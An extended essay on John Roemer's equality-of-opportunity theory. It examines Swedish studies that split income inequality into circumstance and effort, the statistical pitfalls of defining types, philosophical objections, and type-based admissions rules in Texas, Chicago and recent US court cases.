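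Sypnowich answered that if equal opportunity were so radical, it would be strange for political realists to like it. Some contributors had recommended it because Americans accept it more readily than equal results. This shows that the phrase is popular, but voters may not have Roemer's version in mind. Few American politicians who praise equal opportunity would support a tax rate of 65 per cent.

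Other contributors doubted that choice explains much inequality. The economist Ravi Kanbur, in Boston Review's *Use with Extreme Caution* (2023), thought the distinction between choice and circumstance was problematic from the start. Anne Phillips, a political theorist, wrote in Boston Review (2023) that for most people, choices matter only marginally to how fully they flourish, compared with where they started and what their society offers. She criticized defenders of equal opportunity, and she also criticized Sypnowich for wanting society to help people choose better. Phillips pointed out that governments in the United States and Britain already use the language of better choices to push people on benefits into bad jobs.

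Phillips also asked who would decide which pursuits are valuable. This is close to Fleurbaey's concern about preferences, and is at least as serious a problem for equal flourishing as for equal income. A planner who equalizes incomes may misjudge the man with the four-day week, but still lets him decide how to spend his time and money. Sypnowich replied that liberal societies already judge which pursuits are valuable when they subsidize the arts, lend library books for free and teach music in schools.

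As Roemer says, a society can choose flourishing as the objective, treat everything before the age of 16 as a circumstance, and allow its planner to use much more than an income tax. But the formula still averages over whatever inequality remains within types. To let the Danish man with low earnings keep his 97,000 kroner, Roemer has to find another circumstance that explains why he earns so little, or add a limit on inequality, whereas Sypnowich can argue directly that the man would live badly on 50,000.

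## Incomes in Sweden: whether what remains within a type is effort

In the tax study, the planner sorted each country's men into only a few types and attributed every difference within a type to effort. Swedish men can be sorted much more finely because records link their incomes to their parents' incomes, their families and the tests they took for military service. In a 2012 study, Roemer and the economists Anders Björklund and Markus Jäntti divided Swedish men into more than a thousand types. After allowing for the differences between types, they attributed the remaining income inequality, about 70 per cent of the total, to effort.

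### Six circumstances and 1,152 types

Jäntti (2012), in *Family associations in economic status*, sets out the calculation. The men were born between 1955 and 1967, and the researchers averaged each man's market income over the ages of 32 to 38 so that one bad year would make little difference. They used six circumstances: the parents' income when the son was a teenager (four groups), the education of the more educated parent (three), whether the son lived with both parents (two), how many siblings he had (three), and his IQ (four) and body mass index (four), both from military enlistment. Multiplying the numbers of groups gives 1,152 types.

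The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much income varies with each circumstance. To find the contribution of IQ, for example, they compared the inequality of incomes with what it would be if IQ had no effect. The answer depends on which other circumstances they have already removed, so they used the Shapley value, which averages the results over every possible order of removal. The residual is the inequality that remains after all six circumstances are removed.

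Incomes vary more within some types than others, even after the regression accounts for differences in average income. In Roemer's view, nobody is responsible for how much incomes vary within their type, so the researchers treated this difference as a circumstance too. Before counting the residuals as effort, they rescaled them to give every type the same spread. Suppose there are two types of equal size. The standard deviation of the residual, which measures how far men typically are from their predicted incomes, is 70,000 kronor in one type and 10,000 in the other. The common standard deviation, found by averaging the squares, is 50,000. If a man in the first type earns 70,000 more than predicted, 50,000 counts as effort and the other 20,000 as circumstance. If a man in the second type earns 10,000 more than predicted, 50,000 also counts as effort, offset by a circumstance of minus 40,000.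 Each man is equally unusual for his type, so the calculation treats them as having tried equally hard.

The table gives the percentage of inequality that the researchers attributed to each source, using four common measures of inequality.

| Source | Gini | Mean log deviation | Theil | Squared coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' income | 7.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Parents' education | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
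| IQ | 11.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Number of siblings | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Living with both parents | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| Body mass index | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Differences in spread between types | 5.1 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 24.5 |
| Residual, counted as effort | 72.6 | 88.7 | 83.8 | 67.4 |

The familiar estimate that effort accounts for about 70 per cent of income inequality uses the Gini coefficient. With the mean log deviation, which is more sensitive to low incomes, the share is almost 89 per cent. With the squared coefficient of variation it is 67 per cent, but this measure is very sensitive to a few enormous incomes, and its results are erratic. Effort's share by this measure is 89 per cent for men born in the late 1950s and 67 per cent for those born in the mid-1960s, compared with 74 and 71 per cent using the Gini coefficient.

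IQ matters most of the six circumstances when inequality is measured by the Gini, and parents' education hardly matters once the other five are included. One reason may be that IQ differs a good deal within families. Jäntti reports a correlation of 0.47 between Swedish brothers' scores, so about half the variation in IQ is among boys who grew up in the same home, and no information about their parents could account for that half.

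### Why an unlisted circumstance counts as effort

Suppose a planner puts four Swedish men into one type because their parents had similar incomes. The men earn 200,000, 300,000, 300,000 and 400,000 kronor. The planner attributes all the differences in their earnings to effort, so the two men who earn 300,000 seem to have tried equally hard.

The planner then learns that the man earning 200,000 and one of those earning 300,000 grew up in a town where the mine had closed. If society counts this as a circumstance, there are now two types, with average incomes of 250,000 and 350,000. The difference between these averages accounts for half of the variance in the four incomes, so only half is left for effort, even though nobody has worked more or less than before. The two men earning 300,000 also no longer have the same rank, because one is at the top of his type and the other is at the bottom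 of his.

This happens because the total variance is the variance between types plus the variance within them. Roemer (2013), in *Economic Development As Opportunity Equalization*, uses the same fact to measure how far countries have equalized opportunities. If C is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), then

C² = C²(type averages) + Σₜ fₜ (μₜ/μ)² Cₜ²

where fₜ is the share of the population in type t, μₜ is the type's average income, μ is the average for everyone, and Cₜ is the coefficient of variation within the type. Roemer attributes the first term to circumstances and the second to effort. Dividing a type in two can move inequality from the second term to the first, but never the other way. Each circumstance added to the list therefore leaves the measured share of circumstances the same or raises it, which is why economists call that share a lower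 bound.

The bound can be very low. Roemer applied this formula to 22 European countries, with parents' education, in three levels, as the only circumstance. Parents' education accounted for about 3 per cent of income inequality in Austria and 1.5 per cent in Sweden. In the register study, circumstances account for over a quarter of Swedish inequality as measured by the Gini. That study uses a longer list of circumstances, but this does not explain the whole difference, because the two calculations also use different measures of income and inequality.

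Estimates for Brazil differ more widely. Roemer found that circumstances accounted for only 1.6 per cent of income inequality when he used race, urban or rural upbringing and the sex of the head of the household. The economists Francisco Ferreira and Jérémie Gignoux had put the figure at about 32 per cent, using circumstances that included both parents' education and the region of birth. They also used a different measure of inequality, but Roemer thinks including parents' education made an important difference.

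Race still matters in Brazil, despite the figure of 1.6 per cent. In the same data, the least advantaged white type that Roemer examined had higher incomes at every rank than the most advantaged type of mixed race. Incomes vary so much within each Brazilian type that a large and consistent gap between types accounts for only a small share of total inequality. A government that looked only at that share might conclude that it had little discrimination to deal with.

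Comparisons between brothers also suggest that the usual lists of circumstances leave out a great deal. The correlation between brothers' long-run incomes measures how much of the variation comes from everything they have in common, including parents, neighbourhood and some of their genes, without anyone having to list it all. Jäntti gives a typical figure of 0.40 for the United States, so what brothers share accounts for 40 per cent of the variation, while their father's income accounts for only 16 per cent. *The effects of circumstances on long-term income opportunities*, a paper about the baby-boom generation in Sweden, also notes that the small share usually attributed to circumstances conflicts with the strong influence of family background seen in brothers' incomes. The correlation still misses circumstances that brothers do not share, such as a childhood illness that only one of them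 had.

The Swedish study included no women. When economists later analyzed Swedish men and women together and counted gender as a circumstance, circumstances accounted for up to 38 per cent of income inequality. Gender alone accounted for up to 13 per cent, more than any other circumstance they included.

But the measured share is a lower bound only if the missing factors count as circumstances. Roemer and Trannoy point out that some people think a clever person deserves whatever their intelligence earns. A planner in a society that agreed would leave IQ off the list of circumstances. If richer parents also tend to have cleverer sons, the estimated effect of parents' income would then include some of the effect of intelligence, and the measured share would be too high by that society's standard. Whether 27 per cent is too low or too high therefore depends on whether society treats talent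 as a circumstance.

The estimates may also mislead a planner who wants to know what to change. Roemer and Trannoy give the example of lead in a family's home, which harms both parents and children. A study without data on the lead will find that unhealthy parents have unhealthy children. Attributing the children's illness to circumstances is correct, but treating the parents would still leave the children exposed to lead.

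### Too many types

Leaving out a circumstance makes effort look more important than it is, but trying to list every circumstance has the opposite effect, because it creates small types whose average incomes differ by chance. Suppose a type contains only three men, and one of them happened to join a small company just before it grew large. The type's average income will be high, and a planner will conclude that the other two had excellent opportunities.

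The size of this error is easy to calculate in the extreme case where circumstances have no effect on income. If a planner sorts n people into k types at random, the share of the variance that lies between types will on average be

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

In a survey of 5,000 men, 1,152 meaningless types would seem to explain about 23 per cent of the inequality. With a million men, they would seem to explain about 0.1 per cent. If every man had his own type, the types would seem to explain all of it. This is why Roemer wants types with thousands of members, and why he considers Sweden "virtually unique" in having over a thousand types with meaningful distributions of income. A regression also helps, because it can estimate one effect for each level of IQ or parents' income instead of a separate average for every type. But this requires assuming, for instance, that a high IQ makes the same difference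 to the sons of rich and poor parents.

Most countries have only surveys, and researchers who use them have to choose between too few types and too many. The economists Paolo Brunori, Paul Hufe and Daniel Mahler use a method called a regression tree to choose the types from the data. The computer begins with everyone in one group and tests whether income is related to any of the recorded circumstances. If it finds no statistically significant relationship, it stops, and there is only one type. Otherwise it picks the circumstance most strongly related to income and divides the group in two where incomes differ most clearly. It then repeats the test within each new group. In one country the tree might first separate people by their fathers' occupation, and then divide only the children of manual workers by where they were born. A related method, the random forest, grows many trees from random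 parts of the data and averages their predictions, so the result depends less on any one division.

Brunori, Hufe and Mahler applied these methods to 31 European countries. They found that arbitrary choices about types could seriously distort estimates of unequal opportunity and change which countries seemed most equal. Trees make these choices less arbitrary. But a larger survey can detect smaller differences, so a tree may find more types in one country than in another just because more people answered the survey.

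A tree also cannot divide people by something nobody recorded. It splits them by whatever predicts income best, whereas Roemer wants a causal theory of how a circumstance affects people. Researchers still have to decide which facts to include. If they included hours of work, the tree would probably split people by those too, and hard work would count as a circumstance.

### The discouraged pupil

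Even with perfect data and the right number of types, a planner would still have to ask whether the differences that remain within a type are due to effort. Jenkins argues that many are not. In one of his examples, a pupil in a poor town gives up because she feels her bad prospects more acutely than her classmates do. Stereotypes about people from her town may also hurt her more. Yet she gets the same rank within her type as an idle pupil at an expensive private school gets within another.

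Jenkins lists other feelings that might have the same effect, including shame, boredom, loneliness and "self-destructive defiance". Most pupils in her type manage better, but doing so may have been harder for her.

The same difficulty arises with pupils who do well. Jenkins imagines a girl from a poor town who reaches the 90th percentile of her type because she is desperate to leave. The same temperament might have had no effect in a comfortable suburb. Judging her by her percentile gives her credit for determination that depended on how her character matched her surroundings, neither of which she chose.

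Other pupils succeed because of chance events. One child happens to see the astronomer Carl Sagan on television and becomes fascinated by science. Another has a relative who takes a special interest in them. Jenkins himself found Jack Kerouac's novel *On the Road* when he was fifteen, and says it had enormous consequences that it would not have had at twenty. He argues that events like these can change what a person cares about, and so how they respond to everything that happens later. He therefore doesn't accept that luck cancels out over time, even if every type gets its share of good and bad luck.

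This is close to the problem of the young acrobat, which Roemer's planner avoids by comparing the acrobat only with other circus children. But if one of those children is naturally more agile, her parents may notice and spend more time training her, and she may practise harder because she is improving. Since the other children also grew up in the circus, the planner counts all of her advantage over them as effort, even though effort and luck are still mixed within the type.

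Roemer and Trannoy address part of this objection in a reply to Hurley. They describe one child who does well because his parents are rich, and another, from a poor family, who does well through great effort. Some people would say that the second child was just as lucky, because he happened to be the kind of person who works hard. Roemer and Trannoy answer that by luck they mean any source of advantage other than effort. This definition answers the point about a hard-working temperament, but not the cases of the child who saw Carl Sagan or the two equally hard-working men, one of whom lost his job when his employer went bankrupt. Their advantages and disadvantages came from something other than effort, but the Swedish study still counts the effects as effort.

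Other economists treat the residual differently. According to Roemer and Trannoy, Almås and her co-authors include direct measures of effort and count what remains unexplained as circumstance. Lefranc and colleagues refuse to assign the residual to either side, because nobody can tell what it contains. Their choice seems the most defensible when the residual is so large. Effort is also hard to measure directly. Hours of work are an obvious measure, but a man may work part-time because he cannot find a full-time job, or overtime because his employer tells him to.

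### More circumstances and better statistics

Roemer agrees that "episodic luck", such as being in the right place at the right time, affects incomes. He says the only way to deal with it is to measure more circumstances, though he mentions that other methods exist. Measuring more circumstances works when luck follows a pattern. For example, if men in some towns are more likely to lose their jobs, the planner can count the town as a circumstance. But a chance meeting, or a programme that one child happened to watch, follows no such pattern. To record every such event, the planner would need a separate type for each person, and circumstances would then explain all inequality, whether or not they had caused any of it.

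Accounting for the discouraged pupil by listing more circumstances would mean giving the most sensitive children their own type, which makes Jenkins uneasy. He would prefer schools and governments to address her discouragement and the town that caused it. A planner could do this without deciding how far she was to blame.

Roemer also replies, as he does with the smokers, that critics should judge the theory by its results for large groups and not by single cases. He adds that anyone who builds a model has to rely partly on intuition about what to leave out, and that philosophers do the same when they construct theories of justice.

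This defence works well when the planner's task is to compare types. Suppose all the men in a type work equally hard, but half of them lose their jobs by chance and earn 200,000 kronor, while the others earn 400,000. The planner wrongly believes that the men who earn more tried harder, but the type's average is 300,000 either way. The tax study needed only the average income of the least advantaged type, so mistakes about individual men would not have changed the tax rate. If men of one type lose their jobs more often than men of another, the extra unemployment lowers their type's average, and the planner correctly treats it as part of that type's circumstances.

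Roemer and Trannoy make this more precise with a condition proposed by Lefranc and colleagues, that luck be even-handed, meaning that people who have tried equally hard face the same chances whatever their type. If this holds and people of equal rank count as having tried equally hard, the distribution of income should be the same in every type. The planner can check this without observing anyone's effort or luck. If the distributions differ, opportunities are unequal, but opportunities may still be unequal when the distributions match, because the list of circumstances may be incomplete.

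The defence fails for the claim that most Swedish inequality is due to effort, because luck that cancels out in an average still adds to inequality. In the type where half the men lost their jobs, effort made no difference, yet the calculation would attribute the whole gap between 200,000 and 400,000 kronor to effort. The 72.6 per cent therefore includes effort, unlisted circumstances and luck in unknown proportions, which data on more men would not reveal. It is safer to read the figure as the most that effort could account for, given the list of circumstances and the measure of inequality.

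Some people would accept luck as fair if men of every type faced the same risk, as they might accept a lottery in which everyone has one ticket. A luck egalitarian cannot easily agree, because a man whose employer went bankrupt did not choose to gamble, so his loss is still brute luck.

### An age of moral consent

Roemer's age of consent, perhaps 16, is a stronger answer for the discouraged pupil, because he holds nobody below it responsible. He accepts that responsibility might instead grow gradually until 18 or so, but uses a single age for simplicity. Adults should still tell children when they behave badly, because that is how children learn what responsibility means. But children make no "effort" in Roemer's sense, and in *Economic Development As Opportunity Equalization* he concludes that all inequality among children is due to circumstances.

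If the discouraged pupil is 15, this excuses her completely, which is further than Jenkins would go. It also excuses the idle boy at the private school. A planner studying people's incomes at age 30 would count their school marks, their childhood friends and whatever they had watched on television among their circumstances.

The Swedish study records the parents' income and the son's IQ, but not whether he worked hard at school. If a boy left school at 16 with poor marks and earned little in his thirties, the study counts any effect of the marks that the six circumstances do not predict as a lack of effort. If an age of consent were applied, the marks would count as a circumstance. It would also affect how university is treated, since Roemer and Trannoy note that a young person's chance of a place depends on their results at secondary school, which depend on how they did at primary school.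 They would still credit an 18-year-old with exceptional effort if he had done badly at school but got to college by taking extra courses, because his past gave little reason to expect it.

The effect on taxes could be very large. In the tax study, adding IQ to the list raised Sweden's equal-opportunity rate from zero to 25.7 per cent. Suppose a planner who knew men's full biographies up to age 16 found a type whose members earned half the national average, with the lowest income of any type at every rank. With the same assumption about how people respond to taxes, the study's formula would give a rate of about 89 per cent. The figure of one half is invented, but it is not far-fetched for men who left childhood with a criminal record, few qualifications and poor health.

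Roemer expects the objection that this leaves adults responsible for very little. He answers that society should help children early enough that nearly all of them reach 16 with good skills and a good character, rather than lower the age of consent. He recommends publicly funded early education and paid parental leave. In his view, if large differences remain at 16 and lead to unequal incomes at 30, society must compensate the people who are behind. This position is coherent, and it demands much more than most people mean by equal opportunity.

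It also conflicts in practice with Roemer's requirement that types be large, because no two people have the same biography at 16. A planner could get round this by using the biographies to predict each person's income at 30, and then grouping people with similar predictions. These types would be large, and the planner would not need to decide in advance which childhood events mattered. But people's habits at 16 tend to last. If a boy was lazy at 15 and is still lazy at 30, the prediction will already reflect much of his laziness, and the planner will count it as a circumstance. Effort would then consist mainly of departures from the prediction. Some people depart from it through determination, like the student who took extra courses, but others do so because they win a lottery or fall ill. The more accurately the planner predicts people's behaviour from their childhoods, the more of what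 remains is likely to be luck.

The age of consent also gives less protection to adults with the same troubles. Suppose the discouraged pupil does well enough at school and loses hope only at 25, when the last large employer in her town closes. She has the same sensitivity and poor prospects as before, but Roemer's rule no longer excuses her automatically. The planner again has to decide whether her temperament counts as a circumstance.

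### Brain scans and responsibility

Roemer refused when a co-author proposed using brain scans to identify people's circumstances. A scan could in principle show that she is unusually sensitive to disappointment, and a planner could then add this to her circumstances.

As a compatibilist, Roemer thinks people can be responsible for acts that have physical causes. Responsible acts therefore have corresponding brain states, and a person isn't excused just because a scan finds one. Otherwise, every act would eventually be excused as scanners improved.

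Roemer also considers whether evolution gave people a false belief in responsibility because the belief helped them avoid dangerous neighbours. He grants that evolution may have produced the belief, but he regards it as part of who we are and does not call it false. He expects societies to hold people responsible for fewer things as social science explains more of their behaviour.

Roemer's argument about scans works well against treating a correlation as an excuse, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. He counts an IQ score as a circumstance, though it also reflects the state of a person's brain. He can reply that the score measures an ability the person did not choose, while the scan may record a choice being made. But under his own age of consent, the timing of the scan should matter more than this distinction. A scan of a boy's brain at 15 would count as a circumstance whatever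 it showed, because it is part of his biography. A scan of the same man at 32 might reflect his childhood, his later decisions or both.

Compatibilism also applies to only part of what the Swedish study calls effort. It allows that a man can be responsible for deciding to work fewer hours, even though the decision had causes. But it doesn't apply if his income fell because his employer went bankrupt, because he made no decision that caused the loss.

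## University admissions: choosing between the best of different groups

Arif Khan and colleagues suggest that a university rank applicants against others in the same circumstances and admit the top candidates from each group. An admissions office has to decide about individuals, because a place that goes to one applicant cannot go to another. Mistakes about individuals therefore matter more than they do in setting an income tax, which a planner can base on averages. Khan and colleagues still think Roemer's method suits universities. A university place is a chance to build skills, and students share its cost, whereas an employer pays for all of a new worker's training. They therefore expect universities to be more willing than companies to spread such chances widely.

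### Taking the top of each type

Suppose that a university has four places and ten applicants, five from each of two types, with these test scores:

| Rank within type | Advantaged type | Disadvantaged type |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95 | 84 |
| 2nd | 92 | 78 |
| 3rd | 90 | 70 |
| 4th | 86 | 66 |
| 5th | 80 | 60 |

If the university admits applicants by score alone, all four places go to the advantaged type. If it ranks applicants within each type and admits the top two of each, disadvantaged applicants with scores of 84 and 78 replace advantaged applicants with 90 and 86, and the average score of those admitted falls from 90.75 to 87.25.

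Roemer's formula leads to the same choice if the objective is to get a place. The lowest result at any rank is then a rejection unless both types get in at that rank, so the planner raises the lower of the two acceptance rates as far as possible, which means accepting the same share of each type. (Computer scientists use equal acceptance rates as a statistical test of fairness.) If the objective is earnings at age 30, the planner might accept a larger share of the disadvantaged type. Suppose advantaged applicants would earn more without a degree than disadvantaged applicants of the same rank would earn with one. The formula would then give all four places to disadvantaged applicants, as long as a degree raised their earnings at all.

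The university also has to decide whether to rank applicants against everyone in their type or only against other applicants from it. Suppose 1,000 people in each type finish school, and the top 200 of the advantaged type apply but only the top 20 of the disadvantaged type. The weakest disadvantaged applicant did better than 98 per cent of their type, and the weakest advantaged applicant did better than only 80 per cent, but both come last among the applicants from their type. Roemer's argument for using rank is about whole types, so a university that ranks only applicants will underrate people from types in which few apply.

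Arif Khan and colleagues seem to list test scores and research experience as examples of circumstances. Grouping applicants by test score would defeat the purpose, because high scorers would compete only against each other, and the university could no longer use scores to identify who had done well for their background.

### The top tenth of every school in Texas

Texas adopted a similar rule in 1997, with high schools in place of types. A court had banned affirmative action at the state's universities, and legislators wanted to keep the campuses racially diverse. They guaranteed everyone in the top tenth of their class at a Texas public high school a place at any public university in the state. Schools rank the whole class, so pupils are not disadvantaged by coming from a school where few people apply.

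Black, Denning and Rothstein (2022), in *Winners and Losers?*, studied how the rule changed access to the University of Texas at Austin. They identified two groups among pupils who finished school between 1996 and 2002. The "pulled in" pupils were in the top tenth at schools that had previously sent few people to Austin. The "pushed out" pupils were just below the top tenth at schools that had sent many. The researchers had no record of class rank from before the rule, so they predicted it from pupils' courses, test scores and schools. They compared each group with pupils whom the rule was unlikely to affect.

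The pulled-in pupils became more likely to attend Austin and to get a degree from some public university in Texas. Those who enrolled at Austin graduated at about the same rate as its average student. Seven to nine years after leaving school, the pulled-in pupils may also have earned more, though this result depends more on the estimation method. The pushed-out pupils moved to less selective public universities in Texas but were just as likely to graduate and earned no less.

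This outcome is better than the example with four places would suggest, because in that example every gain for one type is a loss for the other. In Texas, the pupils who lost a place at Austin could go to other universities. They would have lost more if Austin had been the only university worth attending.

A high school is a rough substitute for a type. A doctor's daughter at a poor rural school competes only against her classmates, although she shares few of their disadvantages. Families can also change schools, and Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, point to evidence that some Texas pupils did so in response to the guarantee. The guarantee came to fill most of the places at Austin, so the legislature later let the university admit a smaller share of each class automatically. Lowering the percentage at every school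 deals with a shortage of places without requiring a comparison between the best pupils of different schools.

### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

From 1980 to 2009, Chicago used racial quotas to admit pupils to its selective high schools. It then replaced race with neighbourhood. Chicago Public Schools' *Admissions Policy for Magnet, Selective Enrollment and Other GoCPS Schools and Programs* (2022) sets out the current rules. The district scores every census tract on family income, adults' education, single-parent households, home ownership, languages spoken and the test results of local schools. It then sorts the tracts into four tiers with about the same number of children in each. Each school gives 30 per cent of its places to the highest-scoring applicants in the city. It divides the rest equally among the four tiers and admits the top scorers from each.

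The places reserved for tiers follow Roemer's idea quite closely, since they go to about the same share of children in each tier. The other 30 per cent are a concession to merit. *Selective Enrollment High Schools Cutoff Scores* gives the lowest scores, out of 900, that won a place in 2014–15 at the two most selective schools, Walter Payton and Northside.

| How the pupil got in | Payton | Northside |
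|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 898 | 897 |
| Tier 4 (most advantaged) | 896 | 894 |
| Tier 3 | 883 | 879 |
| Tier 2 | 840 | 841 |
| Tier 1 (least advantaged) | 838 | 804 |

Ellison and Pathak used applications from 2013–14 to work out whom the schools would have admitted under other rules. One rule used scores alone. Another gave bonus points to black, Hispanic and low-income applicants, set so that the school would have the same mix of pupils as under the tiers. The table shows the results for Payton, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

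| Rule | Average score | Lowest score | Black or Hispanic | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 99.1 | 97.1 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| Bonus points for race and income | 98.8 | 94.6 | 36.8% | 24.5% |
| Neighbourhood tiers | 98.0 | 89.0 | 36.8% | 24.5% |

The tiers lower the average score by 1.1 points, while bonus points would have produced the same mix of pupils and lowered it by only 0.3. The difference arises mainly because neighbours do not all share the same circumstances. A low-income black pupil who lives in a prosperous area has to compete in Tier 4, and many such pupils with high scores were rejected. Some applicants who were neither low-income nor black or Hispanic got in with scores of about 94 because they lived in poorer areas.

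Ellison and Pathak treat a wide spread of scores within a school as a drawback, because teachers have to pitch their lessons at one level. By their measure, only 28 per cent of the extra spread at Payton was needed to get its mix of pupils. Better use of neighbourhood data could raise that share to 44 per cent, and more complicated rules that ignored race would add little. Black pupils made up 15 per cent of Payton's intake under the tiers, compared with the 28 per cent that racial quotas would have admitted. This fits Betts and Roemer's finding that class is a poor stand-in for race.

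Getting into a selective school did not clearly help the pupils the tiers were meant to help. Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre (2020), in *Increasing Access to Selective High Schools through Place-Based Affirmative Action*, compared applicants just above and just below the cut-offs. Those who got in were generally happier with high school, but their test scores were no higher. Admitted pupils from poorer neighbourhoods got lower grades and were less likely to attend a selective college, perhaps because they ranked lower among their classmates.

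If Illinois had the Texas rule, such a pupil might do better to stay at her local school and finish near the top. Chicago would compare her at 14 with others from similar neighbourhoods, but if she went to Payton, the university would compare her at 18 with her classmates there. She would lose the benefit of the first comparison because the second would define her type by school instead of neighbourhood.

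Roemer also cannot regard a place at Payton as a reward for effort. Chicago bases its scores on an entrance exam and on marks and test results from the seventh grade, when pupils are about 13. They are then below Roemer's age of consent, so nothing they had done by that point would count as effort. Ranking within tiers may still be justified as a good way to find promising pupils.

### What the Supreme Court allows

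Universities in the United States can no longer list race as a circumstance and rank applicants within racial groups. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities may still consider what applicants say about how race has affected their lives, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise", but only if the universities connect it to the applicant's own character or abilities. A university can give an applicant credit for her determination in overcoming discrimination, but not for belonging to a group that faces it.

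Roemer, by contrast, uses the results of a whole type to judge how hard its members' circumstances are, so nobody has to assess one person's determination. Under the ruling, admissions officers have to assess it from an essay, and applicants who write well about hardship will have an advantage over those who have suffered it but write less well.

The changes universities have reported since the ruling vary considerably. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, black students made up about 13 per cent of new students in the years before the ruling and 5 per cent of the first class admitted after it. At Harvard, their share fell from 18 to 14 per cent, and then to 11.5 per cent the following year. At Yale, it stayed at 14 per cent in the first year. The comparison is less exact because more students have declined to state their race. Figures from a few famous universities are also weak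 evidence about the rest.

The ruling did not settle whether a school can choose other circumstances partly because of their effect on racial balance. In October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a case about this from Montgomery County, Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the county admits pupils to four selective middle schools by lottery, but pupils at more affluent schools need higher test scores to enter the lottery. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the affluent schools, and a parents' group argues that the county designed its policy to admit fewer of these pupils. The county says its lottery is colour-blind.

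The idea behind the policy is close to Roemer's. The court opinion in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education et al* quotes advice to the county to compare pupils with "school peers with comparable backgrounds". A lower court dismissed the parents' lawsuit because Asian American pupils still received at least as large a share of places as their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether parents must show that kind of harm before they can argue that the county meant to discriminate. Meltzer (2026) writes in *What a Supreme Court case about magnet school admissions could mean* that the decision could affect admissions in many large urban districts.

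### Apples and oranges

Arif Khan and colleagues recommend that universities rank applicants within types, but they say this gives no guidance on how to choose between the best applicants of different types. Because the procedure compares applicants only with others of the same type, a university cannot use it to rank all its applicants in a single order.

Roemer's method can compare people of different types unless they hold the same rank within their types. In the example with ten applicants, the disadvantaged applicant who scored 84 ranks above the advantaged one who scored 92, because the first came top of their type and the second did not. If the university had three places, it would admit the top applicant of each type, and the applicants with 92 and 78 would tie for the last place. Roemer's formula does not break the tie, because the lower of the two types' acceptance rates would be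 one in five whichever of them got in, or even if the university left the place empty.

Ties between candidates of different types hardly matter for a large university. With two types of equal size, at most one place is left over, and the university could award it by score or by lottery. The problem is much worse for an employer with a single job to fill, because the best candidates of the two types always tie.

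A more serious difficulty for universities and employers is that rank within a type does not predict how well someone will perform. The applicants who scored 95 and 84 may have tried equally hard, but one may be much better prepared for a physics degree.

Admitting the best applicants of each type lowers average performance less if test scores underestimate disadvantaged applicants. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that the SAT, an American college admissions test, underestimates the potential of students who cannot afford to prepare for it and overestimates that of students who can. Suppose that, for this reason, every disadvantaged applicant would perform at university like an advantaged applicant who scored 10 points higher. The two best disadvantaged applicants would then have adjusted scores of 94 and 88. A university that cared only about performance would admit the applicants with adjusted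 scores of 95, 94, 92 and 90, one of whom is disadvantaged. Admitting the top two of each type instead would lower the average by only half a point, compared with 3.5 points if the original scores were accurate.

So some of what looks like a sacrifice of merit may correct for a misleading test. The Texas results give some support for this, since the pupils who gained places graduated at about the normal rate. But graduation is a low standard, and it does not show whether they did as well in demanding courses as the pupils they replaced.

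### People who are qualified now

Arif Khan and colleagues raise a second problem, which remains even if the test is perfectly accurate. Employers need qualified people, and someone who would have been qualified in other circumstances cannot do the work. A bank likewise needs borrowers who will repay. An assessment becomes less useful to the decision-maker the further it moves from people's actual abilities.

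Loan applicants have reason to agree. Borrowers who default end up with worse credit than before, so a bank does not help them by lending on the basis of what they could have repaid with richer parents. A university place is different as long as the student can cope with the course, because they leave with more skills than they had on arrival.

For jobs, Arif Khan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard and choosing by lottery among the people who meet it. A law firm that needs paralegals could require a paralegal certificate, draw lots to decide whom to interview, and train the people it hires. A software company could set a short coding test and ignore whether applicants had been to university. Both employers would get people who can do the job without having to work out how much of a candidate's skill comes from effort.

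A lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard is a sensible way to fill jobs that any of them could do adequately. But it gives up much of Roemer's theory. Applicants who fall just short because of their circumstances get nothing, and how hard the others tried doesn't affect their chances in the lottery. It also works badly when differences above the minimum matter a lot, as they do among surgeons.

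### Short basketball players and surgeons

Roemer accepts that merit should sometimes come before equal opportunity. He notes that people laugh when he proposes equalizing opportunities for short players to join professional basketball teams, even though nobody chooses to be short. He explains that there are few players but millions of fans, who would presumably enjoy the games less if they did. He would still let short players onto high school teams, because some of them might become good coaches.

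Fans and patients do not appear in Roemer's formula, which considers only the people competing for the objective. To take account of them, he proposes that merit should count for more the closer a position is to the people it serves:

| Stage | What should decide |
|---|---|
| Early-childhood education | Equal opportunity only |
| High school admission | Mostly equal opportunity, with some attention to producing skilled adults |
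| Medical school admission | Both merit and equal opportunity |
| Surgeons' qualifying exams | Merit only |

A lower standard on the surgeons' exams would harm patients, because people who pass will soon be operating, whereas a child who gets a place at a good high school has years to catch up before anyone depends on their skills.

The stakes must matter as well as closeness. A waiter is as close to customers as a surgeon is to patients, but few people would mind if a café hired a less experienced waiter from a poor family and trained him. Merit matters so much in surgery because mistakes can kill. Roemer's rule works best for positions that combine closeness with high stakes.

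He also considers the reply of a "militant meritocrat", who says that the stages are connected. If selective schools such as the Bronx High School of Science admit many disadvantaged pupils, medical schools will later have fewer excellent applicants, and the country will have to lower the standard of the surgeons' exams to get enough surgeons. Roemer answers that whether this would happen is an empirical question, not an ethical one. If admitting many disadvantaged students to medical school did make surgery worse, he would conclude that medical school was too late to correct the injustice and society should start earlier.

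Roemer is right that whether standards would fall is an empirical question. But if they fell slightly, someone would still have to decide how much worse surgery could get in return for fairer admissions, and data cannot settle that. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his view that medical schools should weigh both merit and opportunity. If any decline in surgery means it is too late to help disadvantaged applicants, merit has complete priority, and medical schools may favour those applicants only when doing so does not make patients worse off.

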